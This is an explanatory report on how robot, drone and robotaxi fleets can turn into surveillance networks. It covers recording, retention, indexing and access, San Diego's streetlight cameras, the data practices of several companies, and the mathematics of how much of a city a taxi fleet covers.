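# Robot, Drone and Vehicle Fleets as Surveillance Networks, and the Design Choices That Limit Them

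## What would make a fleet of robots or vehicles a surveillance network?

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a household robot, a delivery robot, a drone or a self-driving car. Many of these machines work in fleets, where one organization centrally manages their software, data or operation. They carry cameras, and often microphones, through streets and homes, so a fleet also records many people who have nothing to do with it. A surveillance network is a system in which someone can use recordings from many places to find out where particular people were and what they did. A fleet can become one even if nobody designed it to, depending mostly on what happens to the recordings after the machines have used them.

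### How a picture becomes a movement

Most of the recent progress in robots comes from foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Robotaxis run on one too, as Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explains. A vision-language model is a foundation model that takes in images and text and can describe or search a scene in words. Its training data usually consists of captioned images from the internet, according to *VISOR* (2026), a paper on testing robots. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

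Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the cup in the sink. The model receives the current camera image, the sentence and the present position of the robot's own joints. It puts out a short run of future actions, such as moving the gripper forward, lowering it and closing it. The robot's control system then works out which joints have to turn, and by how much, to bring the gripper to those positions, as *MANGO* (2026) describes. A new image comes in and the cycle starts again. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write this as

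$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

where $I_t$ is the image at time $t$, $\ell_t$ the instruction, $q_t$ the state of the robot's body and $A_t$ the run of actions that follows.

Everything on the right-hand side has the same time stamp. Most of these models use only current data, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process. The robot therefore needs a camera to move the cup, but in most designs it doesn't need stored footage.

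Some newer robots store selected frames so that they can complete tasks lasting several minutes. Developers also use recordings of robots at work to improve their models. Kadam and Parsa describe a model that learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and experts' corrections. This training more than doubled the amount of work it did in a given time on the hardest of its tasks. Results like that give a maker a good commercial reason to collect video from its machines.

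### Why the machines must sense people, and why that is not yet surveillance

A machine that moves among people has to sense them to avoid running into them. Lisondra, Benhabib and Nejat (2025), in *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots*, give the example of a hospital delivery robot that continues through a crowded hallway on incomplete camera or laser data and misjudges how close the patients are. Designers can reduce the detail in the images a robot uses, but Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that heavy masking can remove the cues it needs to find an object. They also note that a robot that scans an entire bedroom to find one thing records many private belongings irrelevant to the task.

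Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that moving machines with many sensors widen the risk of unauthorized data collection beyond that of fixed cameras and microphones. But many cameras, moving or fixed, do not make a network on their own. In 2010 the San Diego police set out to tap public and private cameras across the city, but the local news site Voice of San Diego reports that the feeds were mostly useless because they relied on software incompatible with the department's system.

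Somebody has to watch even a working feed. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organization, observed in 2019 that people in a store generally expect that nobody will scrutinize the video unless something dramatic happens. That expectation rested on the cost of paying people to watch. Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, notes that nobody wants to pay officers to stand watch in places where almost nothing ever happens.

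Software has weakened both obstacles. Programs for police "real-time crime centers" combine data from many sources, which KQED's *Flock Is Catching Flak* (2026) describes as a significant extension of surveillance reach. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* explains that video analytics, software that identifies objects, people and events in footage, turns an overwhelming volume of video into data that users can sort and search.

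Vision-language models make such searching cheaper and more flexible. Older analytics programs recognized only what developers had laboriously trained them to recognize. In Stanley's example, a vision-language model might find a zebra without having processed a picture of one, because its training text describes a zebra as a horse with stripes. Users can type requests in everyday language. In 2025, Stanley put the cost at roughly 10 cents per hour of video. When the industry analysts at IPVM tested one such product, some answers were very impressive and others very bad. A bad answer can also cause harm if a guard or officer acts on it without checking.

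### Four stages from camera to search

The path from a robot's camera to a stranger's knowledge of somebody's day has four stages:

1. Capture. Sensors on the machine record a person or a place.
2. Keeping or uploading. The machine stores the recording or sends it to a server, where it would otherwise discard it after use.
3. Indexing for search. Software labels or describes the recording so that someone can find it by its content, place or time.
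4. Access by someone other than the user. An employee of the maker, a police officer or a thief views the recording or searches the collection.

Much of the data that passes through the second stage is telemetry, which a machine sends back to its maker or operator about its state or surroundings. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists maps, fleet data, remote diagnostics and software updates as part of the cloud side of connected cars. The second stage also includes the retention period, which is how long an organization keeps recorded data before deleting it.

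Suppose a grocery company runs 200 delivery robots. Each records ten hours of video a day, and the company keeps the video for 30 days, so it holds 60,000 hours at any time. One robot passes a man in a green coat as he leaves a clinic. He is a bystander who does not own the robot and never agreed to its terms. If all four stages are open, someone with access can type "man in a green coat near the clinic" and perhaps learn that he comes every Tuesday and which way he walks home.

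The company could close the capture stage by fitting a coarse depth sensor instead of a camera. The robot could still steer around the man, but its data would show little more than an object of human height crossing the pavement. If the company closes the second stage instead, the robot uses each image to steer and then immediately discards it. A remote operator watching live could still notice the man, but nobody could look him up a week later.

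Closing only the third stage gives weaker protection, because the company still has video that someone could later pay to index. Without an index, police who know the hour and place of a robbery can pull the right clip, but someone curious about the man's habits would have to watch everything. That would take one person almost 29 years at 40 hours a week. At Stanley's price, a model could go through the same video for about $6,000.

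Finally, suppose the company indexes its video to find near misses with wheelchairs but lets only its safety team search it. The man's privacy then depends on that rule and on the people who follow it. Unless the company deletes the footage, a later manager can change the rule for existing recordings, a court may order the company to hand them over, or a burglar may steal them.

The company would also have to close a stage for every kind of data, not just pictures. Fan and colleagues describe a household robot that anonymizes faces correctly while its movement logs show frequent, precise trips to fetch medication for tremor, from which a reader could infer Parkinson's disease. They suggest switching off the camera in the most private rooms and relying on sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But an attack known as LidarPhone used a robot vacuum's laser as a microphone,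 and the attackers could infer spoken digits from traces of sound in the beam's reflections off nearby objects. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes that attack in its survey of robots that run on foundation models.

Gong and colleagues organize 96 papers on security and privacy into four layers, according to where a problem starts. The innermost layer is the foundation model, including its training and internal representations. The second is the body, which covers the machine's sensing, planning and movement. The third is the supporting services, such as cloud servers, telemetry, memory and outside tools, and the outermost is governance, which covers responsibility, regulation and effects on society. These layers correspond loosely to the four stages a recording goes through. Capture happens in the body, uploading runs through the supporting services, and who may look is largely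 a question of governance. Research has grown faster on the model and the body, so there is less of it on the services and rules that determine what happens to a recording. The survey also notes that routine sensing, retention, upload and reuse can harm privacy without any break-in, when consent and accountability are unclear.

### Function creep

This drift is usually called function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analyzed the concept. It defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". "Imperceptibly" is the important word because each step looks like more of the same, and people notice only afterwards that the system now does a different job, which they might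 have refused if asked.

San Diego's streetlights are an unusually well-documented case. In December 2016 the city's environmental department proposed new lights with sensors to the council as a way to cut energy costs. General Electric would finance them with a $30 million loan, which the city would repay over 13 years from its energy savings. The sensors would count people walking, cycling or driving through busy intersections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego police ramp up use of streetlamp cameras to crack cases* (2019). A single page in the council's documents listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" beside parking and pedestrian planning. Voice of San Diego found that no one asked about it, and the hearings lasted a few minutes.

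In mid-2018, after a killing in the Gaslamp district, the police asked for the video. They later used footage from the roughly 3,000 cameras in dozens of investigations. In March 2019, long after the cameras went up, the department published its own rules for using the footage. Two councilmen who had voted for the lights learned of the police use from a reporter, and one of them, Scott Sherman, said, "It's exactly how you shouldn't run a government."

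Little had to change at the four stages in this case. The cameras were already recording, and a contractor already held the raw video, which the system deleted after five days. City officials said the cameras could not recognize faces or read plates. The decisive step came at the fourth stage, when City Hall gave the police permission to view the video. This required no new cameras, and the short retention period did not prevent police access, because detectives who know when and where a crime happened can request the video within five days.

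### Built for surveillance, or turned to it later

Other machines are built to watch. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) notes that companies have developed indoor and outdoor robots explicitly for security monitoring, and *Drones and Robots*, a guide by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes patrol robots and drones that police use. License plate readers such as Flock Safety's also belong here, since they are made to log passing vehicles. A care robot, a robotaxi or a Ring doorbell camera is built for another purpose, and becomes part of a surveillance network only if somebody later links its recordings, makes them searchable or opens them to outsiders.

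San Diego switched off its streetlight cameras in 2020 amid protests and later adopted a policy on surveillance technology. In August 2023 the council approved cameras and license plate readers on 500 streetlights, this time openly for the police. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reports that the council voted 7 to 2 for the cameras and 6 to 3 for the plate readers, against the advice of the city's privacy board. The city would keep plate data for 30 days. Under the City of San Diego's *Streetlights surveillance use policy*, camera video is deleted after 15 days unless it is evidence. The second system is arguably more powerful than the first, since it reads plates and keeps video three times as long. Stating the police purpose openly gave opponents a chance to argue before the vote, but it did not by itself limit what the cameras can do.

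The case for access to such recordings is serious. In November 2018, a man pulled a woman into a dark area in San Diego and sexually assaulted her. According to the City of San Diego's own list of cases, streetlight footage helped detectives trace him to a store and identify him, and he pleaded guilty. The camera mattered in that case, though a list of successes cannot show how often other evidence would have been enough. Similar searches could find a missing child or a confused patient who has wandered from home. Operators also need recordings to learn why a machine hit someone.

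People who have done nothing to interest the police may still want to visit a clinic, a church or a demonstration without leaving a searchable record. Perlo and colleagues fear that bad actors in governments or companies could track people's movements around the clock and use what they learn to suppress dissent. Misuse can also happen on a small scale. Stanley imagines a user instructing a camera to "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". In San Diego, council member Vivian Moreno supported the cameras but voted against the plate readers because she was concerned that immigration authorities could access the data.

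## What do these machines record, and who receives it?

Nearly all robotaxis, delivery robots, robot vacuums and humanoids sense the people around them, usually with cameras. They differ much more in what data leaves the machine, how long a company keeps it and who can see it. A customer can find some of this in a privacy policy, but the customer's guests, neighbours and cleaner have usually neither seen that policy nor agreed to it.

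### Robotaxis and delivery machines

A Waymo robotaxi carries up to 29 cameras, along with lidar, radar and microphones. Waymo (2026) states in its privacy policy, updated on 25 August, that it records video inside the car during trips. The cabin microphones record only while a passenger is on a call with rider support or has switched them on. The exterior microphones detect sirens, and Waymo says it has technical and procedural safeguards to limit how much human speech they collect.

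Passengers know they are in a Waymo car, and most have an account with the company, but people on the pavement have no such relationship with it. The exterior cameras are meant to detect important things around the vehicle, but Waymo acknowledges in a passage for European readers that the data it processes about members of the public may include faces and licence plates. It describes this data as limited and says it does not make it public. Waymo also uses material from the cameras and microphones to map local roads and to test and improve its vehicles, so a recording can remain useful long after the car has driven past.

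The policy doesn't say how many days Waymo keeps any of this. Waymo keeps account details and trip history while an account is active. For everything else, it weighs legal duties, possible disputes, audits and "legitimate business purposes", and promises to keep personal information no longer than reasonably necessary. Someone filmed last month can't tell from the policy whether the footage still exists. San Diego's streetlights, by contrast, had a fixed retention period, first five days and later fifteen.

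Europeans who think that a Waymo car filmed them can ask for access or deletion through a form for people without an account, and Canadians have a similar form. This right is awkward to use because the person has to notice the car and remember roughly where and when it passed, and Waymo then has to find that person in its recordings. A company that gets better at finding one stranger in its video can honour such requests more easily, but it can also find anyone else more easily.

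Waymo's list of possible recipients is fairly conventional and includes contractors working on its behalf, a new owner if the business is sold, and law enforcement agencies that make a valid request. An employer that pays for a ride may receive the rider's identity, the times, and the start and end points, and the parent linked to a teenager's account may see the trip live. Google, which has the same parent company, may receive personal information only with consent, to provide services to Waymo, or under the same general rules as other recipients. Waymo also says it may disclose identifiers and records of online activity to advertising partners in ways that California law defines as "sharing" or "selling". Those categories of data do not include camera video.

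A delivery robot carries no passengers, so it records only bystanders and the customer who comes out for the parcel. It travels on the pavement at about walking pace, close to front doors and ground-floor windows. A delivery drone flies over back gardens that are hidden from cars, and it needs a way to check that the ground is clear before it lowers a parcel. Neither machine needs a lasting record of the people nearby to make a delivery. If the operator keeps one anyway, the customer's acceptance of its terms does not count as consent from the neighbours.

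### Machines inside the home

Robot vacuums that do the same job can send very different data to their makers. Matic Robots' *Privacy Policy* states that the company collects no video or audio except during support sessions that the owner has explicitly authorized, since the vacuum does all its processing itself. Ecovacs, which makes the Deebot vacuums, has confirmed that it trains its AI on data from owners who joined its "Product Improvement Program", according to the security writer Schneier in *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*. A spokesperson said that the vacuum anonymizes the data before uploading it and that Ecovacs strictly controls who can view it.

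Owners have to opt in to that program, which is a considerable protection, but pictures of a home are hard to anonymize. Even after software removes the account name and blurs the faces, a picture may still show a letter with an address on it or a distinctive view from the window. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, warned in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the cameras on household humanoids could also capture receipts and bills.

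Humanoids pose a greater privacy risk because many still need teleoperation, which is control by a person at a distance who sees through the robot's cameras. The company 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO. According to Fortune (2025), NEO performed no tasks autonomously during a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter, and an owner who wants it to do something complicated has to let a 1X employee in a virtual reality headset use its body and cameras. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes NEO as on sale for $20,000 but still controlled by an operator in a headset.

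The Jerusalem Post reports that anyone who orders 1X's NEO robot in advance must agree to let operators look into the home, partly so that the company can collect training data. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, called this a "social contract" and told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) includes the remark and lists 1X's safeguards. Operators need the owner's approval to take control, owners can mark rooms as off limits, 1X can blur people so that the operator does not see them, and rings on the robot's ears change colour while an operator is active.

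Those are sensible protections against a stranger looking around the house, but they mostly concern the live view. A company could blur what an operator sees and still store unblurred footage. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, covers the company's website, orders, marketing and job applicants. It contains nothing about the robot's cameras and no fixed retention period. Buyers have good reason to want those details if, as TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* argues, humanoids will never become useful without plenty of data from every user and home.

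Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* covers Spot, a four-legged robot that companies buy for their own sites. It identifies service logs as the files that may contain images and sound, and names the setting that stops the robot from logging images. The owner can change this setting, but a worker whom Spot films probably can't, because it is in the administrator's control panel.

### The $30 cleaning

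Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, has described the exchange more bluntly than 1X. In late July 2026 it began sending humanoids to clean homes for $30 an hour. A human operator and an AI system control each robot together, and the operator sees the home through the robot's cameras. According to the company's terms, quoted in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, cameras on the robot's head and both wrists record continuously, and a customer cannot have the cleaning without the recording. Tau says that its models learn from this video, which "is not a byproduct of the cleaning," and that it does not blur the faces in it.

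The company keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks it to delete it. It also keeps a service record for seven years, listing what the robot cleaned, how long the work took and what went wrong.

Only one operator sees the live picture during a normal visit, but supervisors and support staff may view the recording after a complaint or a safety problem. Tau's engineers and the contractors that store and process data also have access to it. Antipov (2026), in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*, a Russian security news report, adds that the recordings are stored encrypted in Google's cloud and that contractors label the data as part of the processing. Tau acknowledges that its security is still developing along with the service.

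Tau also limits what the robot records and how the footage is used. It has disabled the microphones, so the operator can speak to the people at home but not hear them. The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer books those rooms, and customers can exclude any other room or object. Tau promises never to run the footage through facial recognition or match faces across visits. That promise keeps the footage from becoming a searchable record of people, but the unblurred faces remain in storage, and the protection lasts only as long as Tau or a future owner keeps the promise.

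Tau's prices suggest that the video matters a great deal to its business. CBS News reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make. At $30 an hour, Tau would need more than 1,600 hours of cleaning to earn back the cost of one robot, before paying the person who drives it. The Gadgeteer (2026), a product review site, took a similar view from the customer's side, calling the footage "the entire trade". Tau has since raised its prices. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, lists them as $60 for a weekly visit with two robots and $100 for a single visit.

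Tau's fleet is still tiny. The company told KTVU that it had eight humanoids, most of them used for development, and Newsroom America reports only a couple hundred cleanings by November. Tau aims to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each cleaning took an hour and used one robot, that would produce 52,000 hours of video from inside homes in a year.

### Why companies keep the recordings

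Operators have good reasons to record. After a collision, investigators need to know what the machine sensed and did. A remote operator has to see where a robot is stuck, and video may help recover a stolen delivery robot or show who damaged it. Waymo's policy lists disputes, investigations, safety and fraud among its reasons for keeping information, along with improving its products.

The first few of these purposes need little storage. Remote help requires only a live picture. For a crash or a theft, a machine could hold the last few minutes of video in memory, save them if something happens and otherwise record over them. Training gives developers a reason to keep much more, because any hour of video might be useful and they may want to reuse it for each new model.

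Teleoperation produces particularly good training material. The models described earlier map an observation $o_t$, which includes the camera image and the instruction, to a run of actions $A_t$. A human operator supplies the missing half of that pair by looking at the image and moving the robot. In imitation learning, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, written $\theta$, to make the operator's actual choices as probable as they can:

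$$\max_{\theta} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t)$$

Each term in the sum pairs an image of the home at one moment with the movement the operator made in response. If a robot saves ten such pairs a second, an hour of cleaning yields 36,000. Antipov's description of what Tau stores closely matches this, since it includes video, the robot's movements, its sensor readings, a three-dimensional record of the room and the operator's commands. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS News that the robots will first learn to imitate human performance and later to exceed it.

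The formula also shows why deletion has limits. Once training is over, the company can erase the video of one apartment, but $\theta$ has already changed in response to it. The only sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without those recordings. If a customer asks for deletion after footage has entered training, Tau will not use the footage again, but it says that it cannot "un-train" an existing model. A trained model is much less revealing than a video archive because nobody can simply play back the apartment from it, so deleting the original recordings still removes most of the privacy risk.

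Koch expects to phase out the human technicians around 2028 or 2029. That would remove the stranger in the headset, which may be what makes many customers most uncomfortable. The cameras would remain, and Tau would still have a reason to keep the recordings for as long as it continues to train its models.

### What the Unitree G1 sent

Tau tells its customers in writing that the robot films them. In September 2025 Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, published an examination of the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot was sending data without notifying its owner. It has a depth camera, two microphones and a laser scanner.

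Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, a short technical brief, reports on ten minutes of outgoing messages captured on 9 September. Every 300 seconds the robot reported its condition to outside servers, which Mayoral-Vilches traced to China. The reports contained:

- the voltages, currents, temperatures and charge of the battery
- the tilt and heading of the body, with the torque and temperature of every joint
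- a list of the robot's software services and whether each was switched on
- the use of processors, memory and storage.

The brief also describes channels inside the robot that carry sound, camera video and laser maps, and software that can stream video to a cloud service. Many news reports said that the G1 was sending audio and video to China, but Mayoral-Vilches wrote in the brief that the limited inspection "didn't allow us to confirm this". The confusion is understandable, because the abstract of the longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), lists audio and visual data among the information that the robot transmitted.

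The longer report's own figures make that claim hard to sustain for the period of the capture. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to another, or about 215 kilobytes altogether. On average that is

$$\frac{214{,}679 \times 8}{600} \approx 2{,}900 \text{ bits per second.}$$

Continuous video at the camera's full resolution would normally need several hundred times as much, and even an ordinary phone call uses more. Both documents also give transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second for the two servers. The robot would have sent over 100 megabytes in ten minutes at those rates, so the rates probably describe short bursts.

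The two connections therefore almost certainly carried no continuous video stream during those ten minutes. A ten-minute sample cannot rule out a stream switched on later or sent by another route. The brief mentions a separate connection for the robot's chat function that could carry transcripts of conversations. A longer capture of every connection, made while people talked and moved in front of the robot, would give a much clearer answer.

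The finding about notice is better supported. Mayoral-Vilches found no disclosure of the data collection, no request for consent and no way to opt out, and the robot gave no sign when it was transmitting. It connected within five seconds of start-up and reconnected automatically after an interruption. Mayoral-Vilches argues that this breaches European data protection law. That argument would be much stronger for sound and video than for battery temperatures, but an owner who receives no notice cannot tell which the robot is sending.

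On 29 September 2025, after other researchers had disclosed a separate flaw that could give an attacker full control of several of Unitree's robots, the company wrote on LinkedIn that it had become aware of "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues". It said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon. In the statement, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Unitree did not say what the G1 reports to the company's servers or whether those reports ever include sound or pictures.

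### Employees, contractors and intruders

A company can expose private images to many people without intending to spy on anyone, largely because people are used to label the images. To teach a vacuum to avoid a cable or a pet bowl, developers may have workers outline the object in thousands of images and type its name. These workers also see the rest of the room and can easily copy the images.

In 2022, it emerged that some pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had ended up on Facebook. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* calls this the "toilet fiasco", after the most notorious image. The households had specifically agreed to have recording robots in their homes, but Mozilla doubts they understood that people could watch the video and take screenshots, and they had not agreed to publication. Because the vacuums were test versions, the leak does not show that Roombas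 sold in shops were sending such pictures. The testers had received more explanation than most buyers get, but this did not stop someone who later handled the pictures from leaking them.

Limiting access to employees and contractors who have a reason to look would reduce this risk. Ecovacs and Tau both say they do this, but it is hard for an outsider to verify. Asked about security, Koch told CBS News that Tau has "full control" over its data because it owns the cameras, network and computers. Owning the equipment can help keep outsiders away, but it does little to stop an employee with permission to view a recording from misusing it.

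Intruders can also get access to what these machines record, without anyone's permission. Researchers disclosed a flaw in Unitree's robots that affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum. They first contacted the company in May 2025 and said that it stopped answering them in July. Someone who controls a robot may be able to use its cameras and microphones live, so even a machine that stores nothing is not completely safe. A machine that keeps months of video exposes much more, because the intruder does not have to be watching when something private happens.

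Gong and colleagues found that earlier reviews of robot security and privacy concentrated on attacks and defences and gave privacy less attention. This is understandable, since a successful attack is easier to demonstrate than a contractor's quiet misuse of a file. As a result, there is better evidence on whether someone can break into a robot than on how many people at its maker look at the recordings.

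### People who cannot refuse

Most of the protections described so far depend on the owner, who can decline an improvement program, block off a bedroom or buy a different vacuum. People who work in someone else's home are in a weaker position. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 UK-based domestic workers, including nannies, caregivers and cleaners, about smart cameras and speakers in their employers' homes.

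The interviews concerned fixed devices, not robots, but they are some of the best evidence on what it is like to work under an employer's camera. All 18 interviewees worried about cameras collecting personal information, monitoring their work and intruding on their daily lives. One nanny described an employer's camera that detected crying and turned towards her while she was holding the baby. "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself," she said.

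The same worker found that her employer's smart speaker still stored the name of a previous domestic worker, and wondered what it would keep about her. Others feared that an employer might use the cameras' automatic alerts to measure their performance, for instance by checking how quickly a nanny had responded to crying. Features of this kind let employers use recordings to judge workers, and the employer decides how to configure them.

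He and colleagues conclude that the workers' consent was often largely nominal. Some workers from abroad depended on an agency for their job and residence, and feared losing their visa or future placements if they refused to work in a house full of cameras. Contracts sometimes mentioned only "CCTV" or "security systems", terms that could cover cameras that analyse sound and behaviour. One woman said that her contract for an earlier job had not mentioned cameras, but there was one in her bedroom. She said the employer in that household slapped a colleague after seeing her on a camera using her phone.

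Some workers also saw advantages in video, which could show that they had done their job well or settle a disagreement about what had happened with a child. One who worked for a government official with bodyguards and more than 20 cameras said she felt "100% secure". Several accepted cameras in places such as hallways when the employer had explained them. They objected mainly to hidden or constant monitoring and to having no say over the footage.

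The study is small and recruited its participants from Facebook groups and university mailing lists. It relies on the workers' accounts, because He and colleagues did not interview employers or inspect the devices. It therefore cannot show how common these experiences are, although He and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 44 percent of domestic workers in the UK reported privacy problems at work. The interviews do explain how a person can formally agree to recording without having much choice.

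A household robot would add a moving camera to the same relationship, and possibly a remote operator who is also watching. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau requires an adult to be at home during a cleaning. That adult could well be a nanny or a carer who did not make the booking. According to The Gadgeteer, anyone present can stop the visit at any point, which in principle gives the nanny more power than most of the workers in the study had. If she stops it, her employer loses the $30 unless Tau decides to refund it, and she has to explain why the cleaning wasn't finished.

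One nanny interviewed by He and colleagues suggested a contract in which the worker consents to recording and the employer must erase the videos when the job ends. A worker could also say beforehand whether the employer may keep any of them. With a fixed camera, the employer could probably honor the contract alone. With a robot that sends its video away for training, the employer would also need the maker, which may not know the nanny exists, to find and delete every copy.

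## How much of a city can a moving fleet see, and what can be found in its recordings?

What a fleet of robotaxis or delivery robots can reveal depends on how many streets the machines pass, how often they come back, and how easily someone can later find one person or car in the recordings. Each machine sees a place for only a few seconds, which sounds less intrusive than a household robot recording the same few rooms every day.

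### How few taxis it takes to cover a city

The best evidence on coverage comes from taxis. O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets*, calculated how many taxis a city would have to equip with sensors to scan its streets in a day. They considered using the sensors to monitor air pollution and road damage, and warned that putting them on private cars might raise privacy concerns. Researchers in this field have since moved on to analysing images from onboard cameras, according to *A Governance-Aware Private Cloud Architecture for Scalable Multi-Provider Vehicle-Based Multimodal Sensing*.

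O'Keeffe and colleagues used ten sets of taxi trips from New York, Chicago, San Francisco, Vienna, Singapore, Beijing, Changsha, Hangzhou and Shanghai. For the Chinese cities, they had GPS records of the routes. For the others, they had only each trip's start and end points, so they estimated the route, usually by assuming the taxi took the shortest one. They divided each road network into short segments, picked taxis or trips at random, and counted the share of segments covered at least once in a day.

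In Manhattan, ten taxis covered more than a third of the street segments, and thirty covered more than half. In the four Chinese cities, covering half took between 132 and 227 taxis, or about 5 percent of those on the road that day. Covering 80 percent took about 65 percent of the taxis. "You get the first one-third of streets almost free," O'Keeffe told MIT News when the study appeared in a journal in 2019, adding that covering more gets progressively harder.

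These shares leave out streets that no taxi in the data used. That hardly matters in Manhattan, where taxis used 91 percent of the street segments. In the central part of Beijing that the study covered, they used only 49 percent, so "half the streets" there means about a quarter of all streets. The data also leave out the distance taxis drove without a passenger, so the same taxis covered somewhat more than the study reports.

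### The formula

O'Keeffe and colleagues treat each street segment as a bin. Every time a taxi drives along a segment, they imagine a ball dropping into that bin. The expected share of streets with at least one ball at the end of the day is

$$\langle C \rangle \approx 1 - \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{i=1}^{N_S}(1-p_i)^n$$

where $N_S$ is the number of street segments, $p_i$ is the chance that any one ball lands on street $i$, and $n$ is the total number of balls. To get $n$, they multiply the number of taxis by the average number of segments that each taxi drives in a day.

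One ball misses street $i$ with probability $1-p_i$. All $n$ balls miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the chance that at least one taxi passes is $1-(1-p_i)^n$. The formula averages that chance over all the streets.

Suppose that each taxi drives 200 segments a day, which is within the range of 131 to 366 that the study found in the Chinese cities. The chance that at least one taxi passes a street during the day is then:

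| Street | 10 taxis | 100 taxis | 1,000 taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy ($p$ = 1 in 1,000) | 86% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Ordinary ($p$ = 1 in 10,000) | 18% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| Quiet ($p$ = 1 in 100,000) | 2% | 18% | 86% |

If one street gets a tenth of the traffic of another, a fleet needs ten times as many taxis to have the same chance of visiting the quieter street. So a handful of taxis covers the main roads, while a large fleet still misses some back streets.

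Some streets get much more traffic than others because people keep going to the same places. O'Keeffe and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a simulated taxi that picks a destination, takes the shortest route there and picks another, favouring places it has visited before. The simulation matched the real distribution of traffic in Manhattan, while one in which the taxi wandered at random did not.

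The formula assumes that the balls land independently, which the study calls "a drastic simplification". Real taxis drive along neighbouring streets one after another, but the predictions still agreed well with the data. The suggestion that one coverage curve might fit every city has less support. The curves for the four Chinese cities came close to matching on only one of the days tested, a Tuesday.

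Other taxi studies have found the same unevenness. *Internalizing sensing externality via matching and pricing for drive-by sensing taxi fleets* (2024) cites a finding that about 500 taxis looking for free parking spaces could adequately cover 90 percent of San Francisco's road segments, although the taxis were unevenly spread across the city and the day. *High Resolution On-Road Air Pollution Using a Large Taxi-Based Mobile Sensor Network* reports that taxis with pollution sensors in Shanghai took an average of 4.9 readings per road segment, but the median was only 1.3 because a few heavily used roads pulled up the average.

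### Today's robotaxi fleets

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its connected service area in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometres. Its competitor WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in July, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

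These fleets are far larger than the few dozen or few hundred taxis in the coverage study. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures for 1 September, when Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Its service areas covered over 330 square miles around San Francisco and over 120 in Los Angeles. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five regions, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Expansion on that scale spreads the cars more thinly until the fleet grows to match.

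California's records allow a rough estimate of how often a Waymo car passes a given spot. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September 2026, or about 362,000 miles a day. If the service areas around San Francisco and in Los Angeles contain 20 miles of street per square mile, they have about 9,000 miles of street. Waymo cars would then pass a spot on the average street about 40 times a day, or between one and two times an hour. The rate is probably lower on an ordinary side street, because many of those miles were on freeways and main roads.

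The cars drove 47.9 percent of the miles without a rider. A taxi driver without a passenger goes wherever the next fare seems likely, but a robotaxi operator can decide centrally where its empty cars go. Wang and Feng (2026), in *RoboSense*, propose using this control to monitor traffic. If two cars were about to drive down the same street, the operator would send one along a parallel street that no car is covering.

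Wang and Feng tested the idea in a simulation of a small grid of streets, with robotaxis making up 2, 5 or 10 percent of the traffic. Choosing routes partly for coverage improved the monitoring. When coverage was given the right weight, it also raised the simulated robotaxis' average speed, because the system predicted congestion better. Wang and Feng think the higher speed could encourage operators to take part. The method is meant for counting vehicles, but an operator could also use it to send cars past a particular neighbourhood more often.

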